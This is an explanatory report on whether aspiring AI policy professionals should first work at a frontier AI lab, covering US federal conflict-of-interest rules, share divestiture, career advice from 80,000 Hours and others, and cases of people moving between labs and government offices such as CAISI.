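# Working at a frontier AI lab before a career in AI policy

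## The career choice and the rules on conflicts of interest

Working at a frontier AI lab is one of several ways to begin a career in AI policy. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general AI models. For a first job, newcomers usually choose between working at a lab for some years before moving into policy and starting directly in a government agency, in Congress or at a think tank. The case for the lab is that it builds career capital, meaning the skills, knowledge, contacts, credentials and character that make a person more useful in later jobs. Much of the attraction is technical credibility, because policy employers and officials believe that people with lab experience understand how AI systems work. The case against is that the job may bias a person's judgement, give them a financial stake in the company's success and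 make them look like a representative of industry.

People who want a career in AI policy aim for different employers, and the strictest US rules on conflicts of interest apply to only some of them. Some people want to join the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Others aim for the White House, another agency, the staff of a congressional committee, or a think tank that writes proposals for these government bodies.

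### Three kinds of lab job

Jobs at a lab can differ greatly. Technical researchers train models, test them or study what goes on inside them. Internal governance and safety policy staff write and apply the company's own rules, such as which tests a model must pass before release and what the company reports to outsiders. Lobbying and public affairs staff present the company's positions to lawmakers, regulators and the press.

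The argument from technical credibility fits the researcher best. It fits the governance specialist in part, since she learns how a company makes safety decisions, which few outsiders see. It hardly fits the lobbyist, whose career capital consists mostly of contacts and knowledge of how laws get made. The lobbyist will also have the most trouble losing a reputation for speaking for industry, because that was the job. Federal ethics rules, however, apply in the same way to a former engineer and a former lobbyist, although an official deciding whether to make an exception may consider the person's former job.

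### Conflict, appearance and capture

The revolving door is the movement of people between an industry and the bodies that regulate it. A move from industry into government is called "entry", and a move from government into industry is called "exit". Someone who works at a lab and then takes a government job is an example of entry, and also of exit if she later returns to industry.

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest, such as company shares, could improperly influence an official's decisions, whether or not it does. An appearance of conflict exists when circumstances would lead a reasonable outsider to doubt an official's impartiality, even if nobody has broken a law. Regulatory capture describes a whole system in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. In the classic statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that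 regulation is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Cultural capture can occur without any payment or promise, when officials come to see matters as the industry does because they share a background with its people, admire them or count them as friends.

Each of the four can occur without the others, as an imaginary testing office shows. Ana has a conflict of interest because she secretly owns shares in the company whose model she is testing, but outsiders have no grounds for doubt until they find out. Ben sold all his shares in the same company before leaving it two months ago. He has nothing to gain, but there is an appearance of conflict because a reasonable outsider would still wonder about his testing his old team's work. Regulatory capture can occur even if nobody in the office has any tie to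 industry or sympathy with it, for example if the biggest companies have lobbied Congress into passing a testing law so costly that smaller rivals cannot comply. Carla has never worked in industry or owned shares in it, but she has admired its engineers for so long that she now dismisses the same dangers they do. This is cultural capture without regulatory capture, because her director overrules her and the rules stay strict enough to serve the public.

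### What federal law forbids

US law deals mainly with Ana's problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*, federal rules focus on officials' outside financial interests and rely on disclosure, disqualification and divestiture. Disqualification, or recusal, means staying out of a decision. Divestiture, or divestment, means selling or giving up the holding. Disclosure reaches further back in time than the other two. The Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* explains that incoming officials paid above certain amounts must report their assets, debts and income, and some information about past employers and clients.

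The central provision, section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Advising and investigating both count as taking part, so a tester can break the law even if her boss signs the final decision. Prosecutors need not show that she favoured the company. The interests of her spouse, her minor children and any organisation with which she is negotiating for a job also count. The last of these matters to anyone thinking of going back to a lab. The ban applies only if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest, in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Overview* of the impartiality rules.

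A "particular matter" can be a test, contract or investigation that involves a named company. It can also be a matter "of general applicability", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* define as one that focuses on a discrete and identifiable class without involving specific parties. A testing rule for the few companies that build frontier models would very probably fit that definition, but a broad plan for AI across the whole economy would not.

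Section 208 covers the executive branch, independent agencies, the Federal Reserve banks and the District of Columbia's government. It does not cover congressional staff, who are subject to Congress's own ethics rules, or think tank staff, who work for private employers. A former lab researcher's shares can therefore keep her out of most of the work at CAISI, but this statute would not stop her from drafting an AI bill for a Senate committee while holding them.

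The official who appoints an employee can waive the ban in advance and in writing, if she fully discloses her interest and the official finds it too small to affect the integrity of her work. The standard is looser for members of advisory committees who serve as "special government employees", a category of temporary adviser. They can receive a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The public can obtain copies of both kinds of waiver on request.

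Small holdings of publicly traded stock need no waiver. The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the executive branch's ethics rules, raised the limit for this exemption from $5,000 to $15,000 in its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). The limit applies to the combined market value of what the employee, her spouse and her minor children hold. Agencies can set stricter rules. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208*, an employee of a bank regulator breaks the agency's own rule by buying $2,000 of bank stock, and loses the exemption even though the stock is worth far less than the limit.

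Ben has a recent employer but no continuing stake in it, so he falls under a milder rule, 5 CFR 2635.502 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Personal and business relationships*, 2025). Under this rule, a federal employee has a "covered relationship" with anyone she worked for in the past year. If that former employer is or represents a party to a matter, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she should stay out of the matter until a year after she resigned from that employer. Ana's secrecy would not help her here either, because the reasonable person is someone who knows the facts. The rule covers only matters that involve specific parties, so a new federal employee can work on general rulemaking from her first day.

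The agency can also lift the restriction if the government's interest in her taking part outweighs the doubt about the agency's integrity. It may weigh, among other things, how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion she would have and how hard it would be to find somebody else. The rule expressly excludes her reputation for honesty as a consideration. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a new Securities and Exchange Commission employee who came from a brokerage house. The agency might well keep that employee out of an insider-trading investigation of the firm but allow a review of one of its routine filings.

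Under 5 CFR 2635.503, an official who receives a "covered payment" (an "extraordinary payment" in the 2021 text) from a former employer faces a longer recusal. She must stay out of matters to which that employer is a party for two years from the date she receives the payment. A covered payment is worth more than $10,000, in cash or in an investment such as shares, and the company must have decided on it after learning that the person was a candidate for a government post or had accepted one. Ordinary severance under a written plan that treats everyone alike does not count. The regulation gives the example of a vice president who leaves a company to become an ambassador. The regular severance pay is not a covered payment, but an extra $50,000 voted by the board is. The head of the agency can waive this recusal too, if the sum is too small to make a reasonable person doubt the official's impartiality.

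### A researcher with $600,000 in shares

Suppose a researcher resigns from Anthropic on January 4, 2027, and joins CAISI on February 1. She owns $600,000 of shares that vested over years of service, and the company has promised her another $200,000 of shares that have not vested.

While she holds the vested shares, section 208 bars her from working on any test of Anthropic's models that could move the share price. If a bad result took 5% off the price, she would lose $30,000. She must also stay out of the office's agreements with Anthropic and, very probably, out of drafting a testing rule for frontier labs as a class. It is less clear whether she could work on tests of a rival's model, since a poor result for a competitor may not have a direct and predictable effect on Anthropic, and she would need an ethics official's view. The exemption covers holdings of up to $15,000 and hers is worth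 $600,000, so she would have to sell $585,000 of it to qualify, and a rise in the share price could then put her back over the limit.

Selling everything ends the problem with the vested shares, but it can also bring a large tax bill. The Code of Federal Regulations (*5 C.F.R. § 2634.1001*) lets an official defer capital gains tax on property she sells to comply with the conflict rules, but she must get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale. The Office's *Public Financial Disclosure, Conflicts of Interest, and Certificates of Divestiture* (1996) requires her to put the proceeds into "permitted property", such as Treasury securities or diversified funds. If $400,000 of her $600,000 is gain, taxed at 20%, the certificate postpones a bill of $80,000.

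The U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* makes only serving officials and their close family eligible for a certificate, and it excludes special government employees. If she sells before February 1, she arrives without a conflict but owes the tax. Waiting for a certificate keeps the $80,000 invested for now, but she can't do much of the job when she starts.

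The unvested shares are harder to deal with, because she does not own them yet and so cannot sell them. Employees commonly forfeit such shares when they leave, and if she does, they create no conflict. If the company lets her keep them, she would not break the ban on outside pay for government work, because the U.S. Code allows an official to remain in a former employer's genuine stock bonus plan. But section 208 has no matching exception, and on a plain reading, shares that will vest later give her a financial interest in the company now. Anthropic might try to help by vesting all $200,000 at once. If it did so as a favour to someone entering government, and she received the shares on January 15, 2027, she would have to stay out of its cases until January 15, 2029.

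| Her position | Testing Anthropic's models | Drafting a rule for all frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Still holds the $600,000 | Barred by section 208 | Very probably barred by section 208 |
| Has sold everything and forfeited the unvested shares | Out until January 4, 2028, unless the agency authorises her | Allowed |
| Has sold everything, including shares vested early as a favour | Out until January 15, 2029, unless the agency head waives the recusal | Allowed |
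| Has sold the vested shares but keeps the unvested ones | Probably barred by section 208 | Probably barred by section 208 |

How quickly she can sell depends on which lab she has left. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and staff could sell 10% of their shares that day (Dina, 2026, *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite*). She could have sold about $60,000 worth, but the remaining $540,000 would have been subject to a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), locked-up shares are released in blocks on December 15, on three dates between January 5 and February 2, and then in stages over the following year. Even if she is willing to sell everything, she could easily start at CAISI before the lock-up allows it.

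Someone from Google DeepMind has an easier time, since its parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded since 2004. But Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, by Dina's figures, so a former DeepMind employee who keeps Alphabet shares may need advice before testing either Google's or Anthropic's models. Employees of xAI hold a stake in its owner, SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still private at the start of December and had delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Its former staff have to find a private buyer, often with the company's consent, and cannot use the $15,000 exemption, which covers only publicly traded stock.

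By early 2028 a researcher who has sold her shares, forfeited the unvested ones and taken no parting gift can test her old company's models like anyone else in the office. She may still have close friends there. The Code of Federal Regulations gives a near parallel in which a Defense Department official is testing a jet engine whose chief promoter is the official's lifelong best friend. Friendship is not one of the relationships the rule lists, but the official could still reasonably conclude that outsiders would doubt the result. No rule requires the researcher to recuse herself because she has come to think about AI as her former colleagues do, and neither selling her shares nor the passing of a year changes how she thinks.

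## What career advisers and practitioners recommend

Newcomers who wonder whether a few years at a lab are worth the trouble mostly turn to career advisers or to people already in the field. The usual argument for taking the lab job first has three premises:

1. Policy employers reward proven technical knowledge.
2. Frontier labs are among the best places to get it.
3. The credential helps a candidate more than the suspicion it brings hurts her.

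Even if all three are true, a lab could still be the wrong place to start, because spending the same years in Congress or at a think tank might help her more.

The fullest advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers that do good and considers catastrophic risk from AI one of the world's most pressing problems. Its readers mostly want to reduce that risk, so it judges a job by its effect on the world as well as on the person's career.

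### The 80,000 Hours review

The recommendation in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is "it's complicated". The organisation thinks that a lab job is the best option for some of its readers but that some lab jobs may be extremely harmful. It drew on three surveys of people it regards as experts. The first asked whether readers should be open to jobs that make AI models more powerful, and the other two were follow-ups.

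One anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that a single newcomer hardly speeds up AI progress. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would add only 1/6,000, while the knowledge and connections she gained could do much more for safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to excuse unethical work, and it generally tells readers to build their career capital elsewhere. The 1/6,000 figure is also only right for an average author, which a person good enough for a frontier lab probably isn't. In its review, 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many people it surveyed or how many gave each answer, so it is hard to know how divided they were.

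80,000 Hours published the review in June 2023 and substantially revised it in August 2024. Koehler (2024) announced the revision in a forum post, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, and explained that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about work at frontier labs. The revised review discusses OpenAI at length. The company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in autumn 2023 for alleged dishonesty, and he returned and replaced the board. In spring 2024 several senior safety staff resigned, reportedly in part because they never received the 20% of the company's computing power that it had publicly promised them.

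In early September 2026, 80,000 Hours still had the August 2024 text of the review on its site, with a few later additions. The review therefore predates Anthropic's stock market listing and still names Meta among the four leading companies.

Most of the review concerns the danger of speeding up AI, which depends heavily on the kind of job. 80,000 Hours recommends some jobs in safety research, internal governance and information security. It advises readers to avoid most others, including communications, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. It notes a conflict of interest even for governance staff, who help a company shape the policies that will govern it and its competitors. A future policy specialist who takes a public affairs job at a lab because it is the easiest to get would be going against this advice.

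### How much technical knowledge is enough

Policy employers seem to value technical knowledge. 80,000 Hours writes in a more recent guide, *AI policy in the US government*, that work in industry or technical research is "often more valuable than a generic policy background". It also advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time. Someone who has built relevant career capital outside government may do better, which is a point in favour of working at a lab first.

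But the knowledge required is modest. 80,000 Hours tells its readers, "You don't need to be a leading researcher," as long as they can credibly demonstrate familiarity with AI. It lists jobs at AI companies as one credential among several, alongside technical degrees, AI-relevant research, courses and fellowships. One course it recommends takes six days full time, and some of the course's alumni have gone on to CAISI and to RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the government. They presumably had other qualifications too. Still, someone who already has a computer science degree may need much less than three years at OpenAI to convince a Senate office that she understands AI.

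Someone moving from a lab into policy will also need skills that a lab does not teach. 80,000 Hours thinks political and relationship-building skills matter as much in government as expertise does. In *The US AI policy landscape*, it also warns people early in a policy career against "tunnel vision on AI policy roles". An intern in Congress spends much of the day answering phones and won't get to specialise in AI risk, but she learns how Washington works and meets people who may hire her later. Strong performers can rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, about as long as many people would spend at a lab before moving. 80,000 Hours adds that some AI policy credentials are valued more in tech policy circles than in the rest of Washington.

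The organisation makes an exception for people who expect the most important decisions on AI within three to five years, saying they should probably focus on AI sooner. It suggests short master's degrees, fellowships that place people in government quickly, and jobs on congressional staffs for this group. It does not list lab jobs among these options.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, wrote in response to career questions that his team included people trained in political science, law, economics and philosophy as well as computer science (Brundage, 2024). He said no formal credential would assure him that a candidate could add value, and he called written work "in some sense the currency" of AI policy careers. He was describing recruitment to a lab's own policy team, so a regulator may want something different. He thought that someone who starts with no technical skills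 gains a lot from learning the basics, with diminishing returns after that, and that much of this learning can come from experimenting with AI systems at home.

Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, observes in his forum posts (*All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*) that applicants often have great credentials but still do not fit the roles, which require a particular skill set and a good deal of background in the field. He was writing about AI safety and related jobs generally.

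The advice suggests that technical knowledge helps in a policy career, but mostly up to a threshold. Beyond that, another year of lab work probably helps someone applying to CAISI, whose staff test models, far more than someone applying to work for a congressional committee.

### What a lab teaches

80,000 Hours argues strongly that labs are good places to learn, because they build the most capable models and employ many of the people who will most influence how AI develops. Employees can see first-hand what the systems do badly and how a company behaves when a competitor is about to release something. The organisation thinks that early in a career this experience can matter more than the good someone does in the job itself, because junior employees have little direct effect and many years left to use what they learned. It rates the career capital, for many people, as among the best they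 can get "for working in AI safety". That field is broader than policy and includes a lot of technical research, for which lab experience is more obviously useful.

Brundage agreed that outsiders know less than companies about the state of the technology, but wrote that governments know more about which policies are feasible and likely. A researcher who moves from a lab to an agency still has to learn about the policies. He also thought the labs' advantage was shrinking, because people who once had to be in industry to work close to the newest systems could increasingly do so in government. 80,000 Hours likewise lists CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute as places to develop many of the same skills.

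Brundage warned that staff in industry and government find it harder to publish their findings and personal ideas, because readers may take them for the organisation's official position. The usual argument for learning inside a company leaves out this drawback. If policy employers judge candidates by their written work, a lab employee can spend three years learning a great deal and have little to show a think tank, while someone who spent those years writing about AI at a university may know less but have ten papers to send. This matters less for a job at CAISI, where an interviewer can test a candidate directly, than for a job that consists of writing.

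Brundage advised people to get experience in several sectors, as he had done. He worked at the US Department of Energy and in academia before joining OpenAI. He therefore brought policy experience to a lab, the reverse of the path that the three-premise argument supports.

### What the credential costs

The weakest of the three premises is that the credential outweighs the suspicion. Brundage wrote, while still at OpenAI, that it is hard for people in industry to be seen as neutral: "maybe informed, but not neutral". He thought academics and people at nonprofits had a better chance of being seen as impartial. He was talking about current employees. A former employee has a better claim to independence, especially if she left long ago and no longer holds shares.

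80,000 Hours expects some employers to worry about a candidate's past work at a lab. It says governments and independent evaluators, the outside organisations that test labs' models, might be especially concerned if the candidate keeps a financial stake in the lab. For jobs in the executive branch, conflict-of-interest rules already make such a stake a practical problem. 80,000 Hours gives no example of an employer turning a candidate down over these concerns.

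At least one evaluator was willing to hire directly from a lab. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move from Anthropic to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton publicly criticised the whole industry on leaving, saying, among other things, that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. An evaluator may find such a critic easier to trust than someone who left on good terms and said nothing. One case also cannot show how evaluators treat former lab staff in general.

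Former OpenAI employees' silence about the company used to be especially hard to interpret, because until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. These forbade them to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher there, was prepared to lose about 85% of his family's net worth to stay free to criticise it. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry.

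For someone heading into policy, such an agreement would be worse than owning shares, which she can disclose and sell. If she had signed OpenAI's agreement, she could not have given a Senate committee her honest opinion of the company or explained her silence, and her colleagues could not have known whether she was being cautious or approved of the company. 80,000 Hours thinks a lab could still press former staff not to act against its interests. It would be sensible to ask about exit terms before accepting an offer.

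High pay also makes it harder to leave, a problem usually called "golden handcuffs". Labs often reward employees for staying, at least for the first few years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should. A researcher with $200,000 of unvested shares, as in the earlier example, may well plan to leave for government in January and then find a reason to wait until the next batch vests. Somebody who intends to stay for two years can end up staying for five, and government salaries will look smaller each year.

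Some of the people the organisation consulted also warned that a lab may change an employee's views through social influence rather than good reasons. The organisation thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading labs are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, and it accepts that colleagues may also persuade her with good arguments. However, she may not be able to tell which has happened. Lab staff are a selected group who tend to believe in their company's decisions, so the opinions she hears at work are a biased sample. This is cultural capture at the level of the individual, and career advisers can only report that people worry about it.

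80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep friends outside the company, stay in touch with people who take the risks seriously, and save enough money to be able to quit. It thinks the work suits people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. Few people judge their own sensitivity to social pressure well, so savings and outside friends are probably more dependable protection than believing oneself resistant to it.

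Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. According to McKay, in *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*, he left because OpenAI was increasingly limiting what he could publish and because he wanted to speak about AI policy independently. He wrote that he hoped to influence AI's development "from outside the industry rather than inside". Both reasons match drawbacks he had described in his advice six months earlier. Fortune (2024) noted an earlier dispute over research at OpenAI, in which Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Brundage has since founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier labs. Although he had to leave OpenAI to do work that depends on independence, his years there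 evidently did not prevent him from doing it.

### Calls to stay away from the labs

Some critics think that safety-minded people should not work at the labs. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to researchers at the companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He thought the companies' leaders had warned of the danger for years without doing enough about it. He granted that researchers have "real reasons" to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has.

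Bengio also admitted that, as a university professor, he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his life's work could not do harm. Turning down a lab job therefore does not guarantee that a newcomer will avoid motivated reasoning about AI, although working at a lab adds a salary and shares to the motives.

His appeal applies only partly to someone who wants to work at a lab for two years and then in government, since she would be doing what he asks, only later. He would presumably reply that she would spend those two years helping to speed up the race, and that there may not be enough time for her plan to work. But he also doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time, and if he is right, starting in a government agency looks less promising too. He suggests technical work at nonprofits such as his own instead.

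Others have criticised 80,000 Hours for sending people to the labs. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (July 2024), Raemon accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless and of failing to prioritise meaningful safety work, and argued that career services should stop giving it free help with recruitment. Raemon accepted that working there might still make sense for some people, but thought doing so usefully would take a lot of skill and knowledge of the company, so a public job board was the wrong way to find such people.

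Barnes replied that a listing is not an endorsement. He said the board exists to show people jobs where they can work on important problems or build the career capital to do so later, and that a good job can exist at a company whose mission he disagrees with. He had also lost confidence in OpenAI and had cut its listings to information security and direct safety work. This was a change, because the organisation had responded to an earlier complaint by defending its listing of lab jobs, including those outside safety.

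Raemon then asked how Barnes could know that a job with "alignment" in its title was really about making AI safe. Barnes said he relied largely on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams and would reconsider if their published research did not match. This is a weak check for a newcomer, because a team can take a year or more to publish and she has to decide before then. Other critics in the discussion objected that readers would take any listing by 80,000 Hours as a recommendation despite the disclaimers, and the organisation reworded them.

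In a later complaint, an academic who had written a report with OpenAI's policy researchers said that working with them had increased his trust in the company. The researchers had supported outside oversight and whistleblower protection, and did not know that OpenAI's leadership was at the same time writing contracts that punished departing staff for criticism. By his account, well-meaning policy staff can make a lab look more trustworthy than it is. This harms the public, and it can happen even if the job greatly helps the employee's career.

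### The advisers' own ties to the labs

Several of these people have a stake in the question, and some disclose it. 80,000 Hours states in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of its largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Williams (2026) argues more broadly, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, that effective altruism, the movement from which 80,000 Hours emerged, has grown too close to AI companies. Such ties would lead one to expect advice that favours labs, so 80,000 Hours' warnings against most lab jobs are more persuasive than its praise for the career capital such jobs provide.

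Brundage cautioned that his experiences, including his job at OpenAI, probably biased him. His remark that industry staff do not look neutral is more credible because it went against his own interest as one of them. Bengio may well be right about the labs, but he was also trying to recruit the employees he was appealing to. He told them that LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, had just won more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments and lacked "time, and people like you".

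Advisers and practitioners agree on more than their disputes suggest. Nearly all of them think that labs offer knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, and that working for one makes it harder to be independent. Their advice is good evidence of what experienced people believe, but much poorer evidence of how careers turn out. None of them tracked people who started at labs and similar people who started in government to see who got further. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence" and names former OpenAI staff who have done well since, including Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. It does not say how many others applied for government jobs and were turned down.

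## What happened to people who moved between labs and government

In April 2026 the US government chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI, and dropped him within days. His is the clearest case of someone apparently losing a government job because of lab experience, although the two published accounts disagree about what happened.

### Collin Burns at CAISI

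Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post extract that Slashdot ran as *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Two of the sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration. One of the two added that some senior White House figures had heard nothing about his selection beforehand.

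The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department first picked Burns but, while he was still being onboarded, settled on Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. A spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership" and gave no reason for dropping Burns.

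The Post's version is more convincing. The department did not explain why it had preferred Burns a few days earlier. Fall resigned after three months, and a Commerce official then said the department had always intended his appointment to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation. A department that wanted a better long-term director would hardly have replaced Burns with a temporary one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) noted that CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

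The objection seems to have been to one company and not to industry experience in general, since the Post's sources named Anthropic as the problem, not OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that two months earlier, Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards that restricted the Pentagon's use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a "supply chain risk". But Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the Pentagon would accept essentially the same limits from OpenAI, so the dispute over those limits does not fully explain why Anthropic was out of favour.

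A newcomer can do little to guard against this. Someone choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 cannot know which will be on bad terms with the government when she applies for a federal job in 2029.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the post. If so, Burns had dealt with the conflict of interest that matters most under the law before he lost the post.

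### The US Tech Force

The same administration was also recruiting from other AI companies on a large scale. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, launched the US Tech Force to modernise government technology. Its 29 initial partners included OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic was not among them, but this is weak evidence that the administration excluded it, since the launch came two months before the Pentagon dispute and the company may not have wanted to join.

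OPM wants 1,000 young technologists to serve two-year terms, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). The partner companies also supply more than 100 managers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). These managers take unpaid leave instead of resigning, and OPM does not make participants sell their shares.

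Federal law bans outside pay for government work, so shares that had not yet vested needed a legal opinion. The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) that such shares can generally keep vesting while the employee serves in government, because the company awarded them for earlier work and not for the government job. The opinion assumed that members would stay out of any matter affecting their own company. It also assumed a large, publicly traded employer, so someone on leave from OpenAI, which is still private, can rely on it less.

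A Tech Force manager can therefore keep her shares and her place at the company, while Burns gave up both and lost the government post anyway. But Burns would have led the office that tests his former employer's models, whereas OPM told the Justice Department that Tech Force members would work on "discrete technology projects" at GS-14, a grade near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and would not make policy. Someone who wants to leave a lab to write AI rules will not find that work in the Tech Force, at least as OPM describes it.

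Scott Kupor, OPM's director, has made the fullest case for accepting some risk of conflict. He came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) pointed out that federal employees make up less than 2% of the American workforce, and argued that making people choose between a public and a private career cuts the government off from the other 98%. Nearly anyone the government would want to borrow from a company has substantial unvested pay, and he thought asking them to forfeit it would be "unworkable".

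Kupor also told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that he would not dismiss the danger of conflicts. He complained that government tends to see a small risk and stop there, without asking what it might gain. He said OPM would contain the risk by, for example, keeping people from industry out of procurement decisions.

Ethics lawyers remained skeptical. Richard Painter, who advised George W. Bush's White House on ethics, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" in that administration. He doubted that recusal would be easy, since nobody yet knew exactly what the recruits would do. Michael Fallings, a lawyer in private practice, asked whether someone on leave would be more loyal to the company or to the government.

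Kupor's argument is strongest for jobs such as rebuilding the Internal Revenue Service's computer systems. The agency lost about a quarter of its technology staff in 2025, and an engineer on leave from Google could help a lot there without working on anything that matters much to Google. The argument is weaker for CAISI, where a tester with shares in a lab would have to recuse themselves from most of the work.

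### Who works at the testing offices

Paul Christiano, unlike Burns, has had a long career in government. He led work at OpenAI on model alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. In 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that he still held the post in the summer of 2026. By then the institute had a new name, a new president was in office, and two directors had come and gone, in addition to Burns, who lasted four days. That Christiano kept his job is further evidence that the White House did not object to lab experience as such.

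Jade Leung, a former OpenAI employee, is chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reports that her institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Neither body can force a company to do anything, but the British one appears to have more influence on the rest of its government.

CAISI's technical staff have had much less influence. In June 2026 the administration stopped the office from publishing its model assessments. That same month, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's newest models. CAISI had apparently tested at least one of them days before, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, such as the chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary. Technical credibility can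 get someone a lasting job in government without giving them much influence over its decisions.

Other early leaders of the US institute came from outside the frontier labs. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, came from the White House in February 2024 and announced her departure a year later (Fortune, 2025). Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, started on the same day as Christiano and stayed until January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) told an audience of safety researchers that he had "no technical training". He said one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford lent him to an institute that Congress had never funded.

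The division of labour inside the institute fits the view that lab experience matters most for technical posts. Christiano was responsible for developing the tests, while Reich helped to launch an international network of similar institutes with ten founding members. Running the office and negotiating with other governments evidently did not require lab experience. Fall had worked in government and academia, and Arvind Raman, the acting director who followed him, was a former dean of engineering.

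Even so, Reich is a poor model for a newcomer. He was already a professor at a famous university and had published a book on technology policy, and few people at the start of a career can offer to work for free. Kelly's route is easier to copy because she moved from one government job to another.

### From government to the labs

The labs also hire from government. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of such moves, published *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, which counted more than 100 senior Biden administration officials who had moved to the AI industry. OpenAI had hired 22 of them and Anthropic 14, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

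Only some of the officials in the total went to frontier labs, because the Project also counts those who joined chip makers, consultancies, lobbying groups and investment firms. Its researchers searched for former officials at AI companies and did not count those who went elsewhere, so the tracker can't show what share of Biden's officials joined the industry. It also can't show whether any of them had favoured the industry while in office.

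The Project wants the next Democratic administration to keep senior people from AI companies out of high-level posts, especially those involving AI policy or procurement. Suppose a woman left Biden's Commerce Department for OpenAI in 2025 and hopes to return to government in 2029. Under the ordinary conflict rules, she could work on matters involving OpenAI after selling her shares and waiting at most a year or two. If the new administration did what the Project asks, she would be kept out of the posts her time at OpenAI had best prepared her for, even if she sold her shares and waited.

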